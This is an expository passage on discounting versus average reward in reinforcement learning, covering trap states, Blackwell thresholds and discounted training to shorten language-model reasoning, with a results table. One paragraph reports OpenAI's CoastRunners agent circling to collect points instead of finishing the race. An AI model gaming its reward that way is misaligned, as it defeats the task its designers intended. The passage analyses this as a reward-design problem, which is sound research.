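The span bound fails when the best gain depends on where the agent ends up. Zurek and Chen's 2024 paper gives an example with three states. In the first state, a safe action leads to a reward of 0.5 per step forever. A risky action gives a reward of 1 each time, but has a 1/T chance of sending the agent to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The best policy takes the safe action from the start, and the span of the bias is 0.

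A discounting agent chooses the safe action only if its effective horizon is longer than T + 1 steps. With T equal to a million and γ = 0.9998, it takes the risky action, which gives a discounted value of about 0.995 but a long-run average of 0. Learning is also harder, because it takes around a million samples of the risky action to see it fail once.

To cover such cases, Zurek and Chen add a second quantity, B, the longest expected time any policy spends in states it will eventually leave for good. In the example, B is T. With γ = 1 − ε/(B+H), a discount-optimal policy has an average reward within 3ε of the best from every starting state. The number of samples needed per state-action pair becomes about (B+H)/ε², and a lower bound shows that the dependence on B is unavoidable.

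These results assume a simulator, where the learner can try the risky action a million times without consequences. An agent that learns in the real environment may be able to fail only once, so it needs a suitable prior, safe hints or an advisor to deal with traps. If every mistake is reversible, a growing horizon can be enough without these aids. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that when the effective horizon grows without limit, an agent in a weakly communicating finite environment can regain most of the value by switching to the best policy, even if it can't see the state.

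### The dispute over discounting

Reinforcement learning researchers have long disagreed about whether the objective of a continuing task should include a discount factor. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* reported that several researchers considered average reward closer to the problem they wanted to solve, but that the average-reward algorithms of the time had convergence problems or failed to find bias-optimal policies. In 2021, Dewanto and Gallagher described discounting as still the more popular criterion, but argued for maximising average reward directly, with the finer criteria of the ladder available to break ties.

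The best argument against discounting is that more data can't correct a wrong objective. If a designer adds a discount factor γ to a task that has none and sets it too low, the agent prefers the wrong policy even with a perfect model. In *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Denis (2019) adds that designers often set γ to around 0.9 without giving a reason.

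Defenders of discounting treat γ as a setting to tune, like the strength of a regulariser, which keeps a model simple so that it doesn't fit noise. Denis recounts an error bound from this literature. Its first term is the loss from planning with γ when a larger γ* is the real target, and its second is the loss from estimating the model:

(γ* − γ)/((1−γ*)(1−γ)) + a term of order 1/((1−γ)²√n).

Lowering γ raises the first term and reduces the second, so an intermediate value may be best when data are scarce. The bound is a weak numerical guide. For γ* = 0.999 and γ = 0.99, the first term alone is 900, and the most any policy can lose is 1,000.

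Zurek and Chen's 2026 results give defenders of discounting better support. When the diameter is much larger than the span, a tuned discount factor has a better guarantee than the method without discounting, and an example from their earlier work shows that that method can't always match it. But this advantage depends on letting γ approach 1 as data accumulate, so it doesn't extend to a fixed γ.

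Denis also argues that a γ above the Blackwell threshold may not be enough. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.01 per step, or walk 1,000 steps without reward to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. Walking is better when γ^1000 is above 0.01, so the threshold is about 0.9954. Just above it, the two policies have almost the same discounted value, although the long-run average reward is 1 for walking and 0.01 for staying. An algorithm that is only guaranteed to come within some tolerance of the Blackwell-optimal policy's value can therefore return either policy.

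Denis tested this on a small MDP with delayed Q-learning, an algorithm whose policy is nearly discount optimal with high probability. With γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold and a tolerance of 0.05, all five runs settled on a policy that wasn't even average optimal, after about 26 billion steps each. With γ = 0.85, slightly further above the threshold, and a tolerance of 0.1, all five found the Blackwell-optimal policy. At this γ, the two policies differed in value by only about 0.0025, far less than the tolerance, so the algorithm's guarantee doesn't explain the success.

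To avoid this problem, the designer should use the span bound to choose γ from the span and the tolerance, instead of aiming for the Blackwell threshold. In the walking example, the span is 1,000 but the effective horizon at the threshold is only about 217 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing there. At γ = 0.99999, it guarantees an average reward within 0.01 of the best. Staying then has a scaled value of 0.01 and walking 0.99, which differ by more than any reasonable tolerance. Choosing γ this way still requires some knowledge of the problem. Denis proves that any chosen γ can be too low if the designer doesn't know the distance and both rewards.

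A disappointing policy can result from the reward rather than from γ. Denis discusses CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which OpenAI's agent circled to collect points instead of finishing the race, and suggests that a low γ could explain this. That explanation is possible only if finishing earns more in the long run. If circling earns more, a larger γ makes circling more attractive, and the designer has to change the reward.

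### Training language models to reason with a discount

In some tasks, the designer wants the agent to prefer earlier reward. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reinforcement learning often makes these steps longer and more expensive. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses a discount factor below 1 to shorten them.

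In their MDP, the state is the text so far and an action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The only reward comes at the end: 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer that ends at step τ has a discounted reward of γ^(τ−1), which is about 1 − (1−γ)(τ−1) when γ is close to 1. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct responses, the expected discounted reward is

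p − (1−γ)p(L−1) + terms of order (1−γ)².

For γ close enough to 1, any difference in p outweighs all other differences, so a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest correct responses. On the ladder, every policy has gain 0 because the reward stops. The d = 0 criterion compares accuracy, and the d = 1 criterion compares length.

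The formula doesn't include the length of wrong responses, so a model can still ramble on questions it gets wrong under the theorem. A small fixed penalty per token would discourage that too. Ayoub and colleagues expect such penalties to prioritize accuracy over length in the same way.

If the discount factor γ is too low, a shorter but less accurate policy scores higher. Suppose one policy is always right after 300 tokens and another is right 90% of the time after 100. The accurate policy scores higher only if γ^200 is above 0.9, so γ must be above about 0.9995.

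The theorem assumes a maximum response length, finitely many states and actions, and a deterministic check of the final answer. The proof that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists also requires a finite set of candidate policies. During training, a model chooses tokens at random from adjustable probabilities, which allows infinitely many policies. Ayoub and colleagues get a finite set by considering the deployed model, which always picks the most probable token. The theorem describes the best policy in that set, but training may not find it.

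They also derive a bound on the Blackwell threshold, but it counts every possible text as a state and is far too close to 1 to use. In practice, they lower γ from 1 until training accuracy starts to fall. They discount the reward for correctness according to the number of reasoning tokens, but don't discount the reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on grade-school problems fell by 0.5% to 1%, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or the final zeros of long numbers. Penalizing the model for moving too far from a regularly updated copy of itself keeps it from learning to stop early and forgetting how to reason. Where discounting left a model with less text to learn from, they adjusted the number of responses to make the comparison fair.

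The experiments used four open models from 2024 and several sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy is the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, and length is the mean number of tokens per response.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discounted | Length, no discount | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
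| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
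| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points on GSM8K and MATH, where the results average three training runs. The large gains on AMC come from a few dozen problems. The theorem doesn't predict these gains, since discounting can't raise the highest accuracy available to a set of policies. The gains may be due to chance, or to shorter responses making training easier.

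For each model, Ayoub and colleagues reported the discounted run with the shortest responses among those whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run's. The results in the table therefore show that a suitable γ existed for each model, and that its accuracy mostly carried over to the test problems. In a separate test on the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses, but accuracy could fall.
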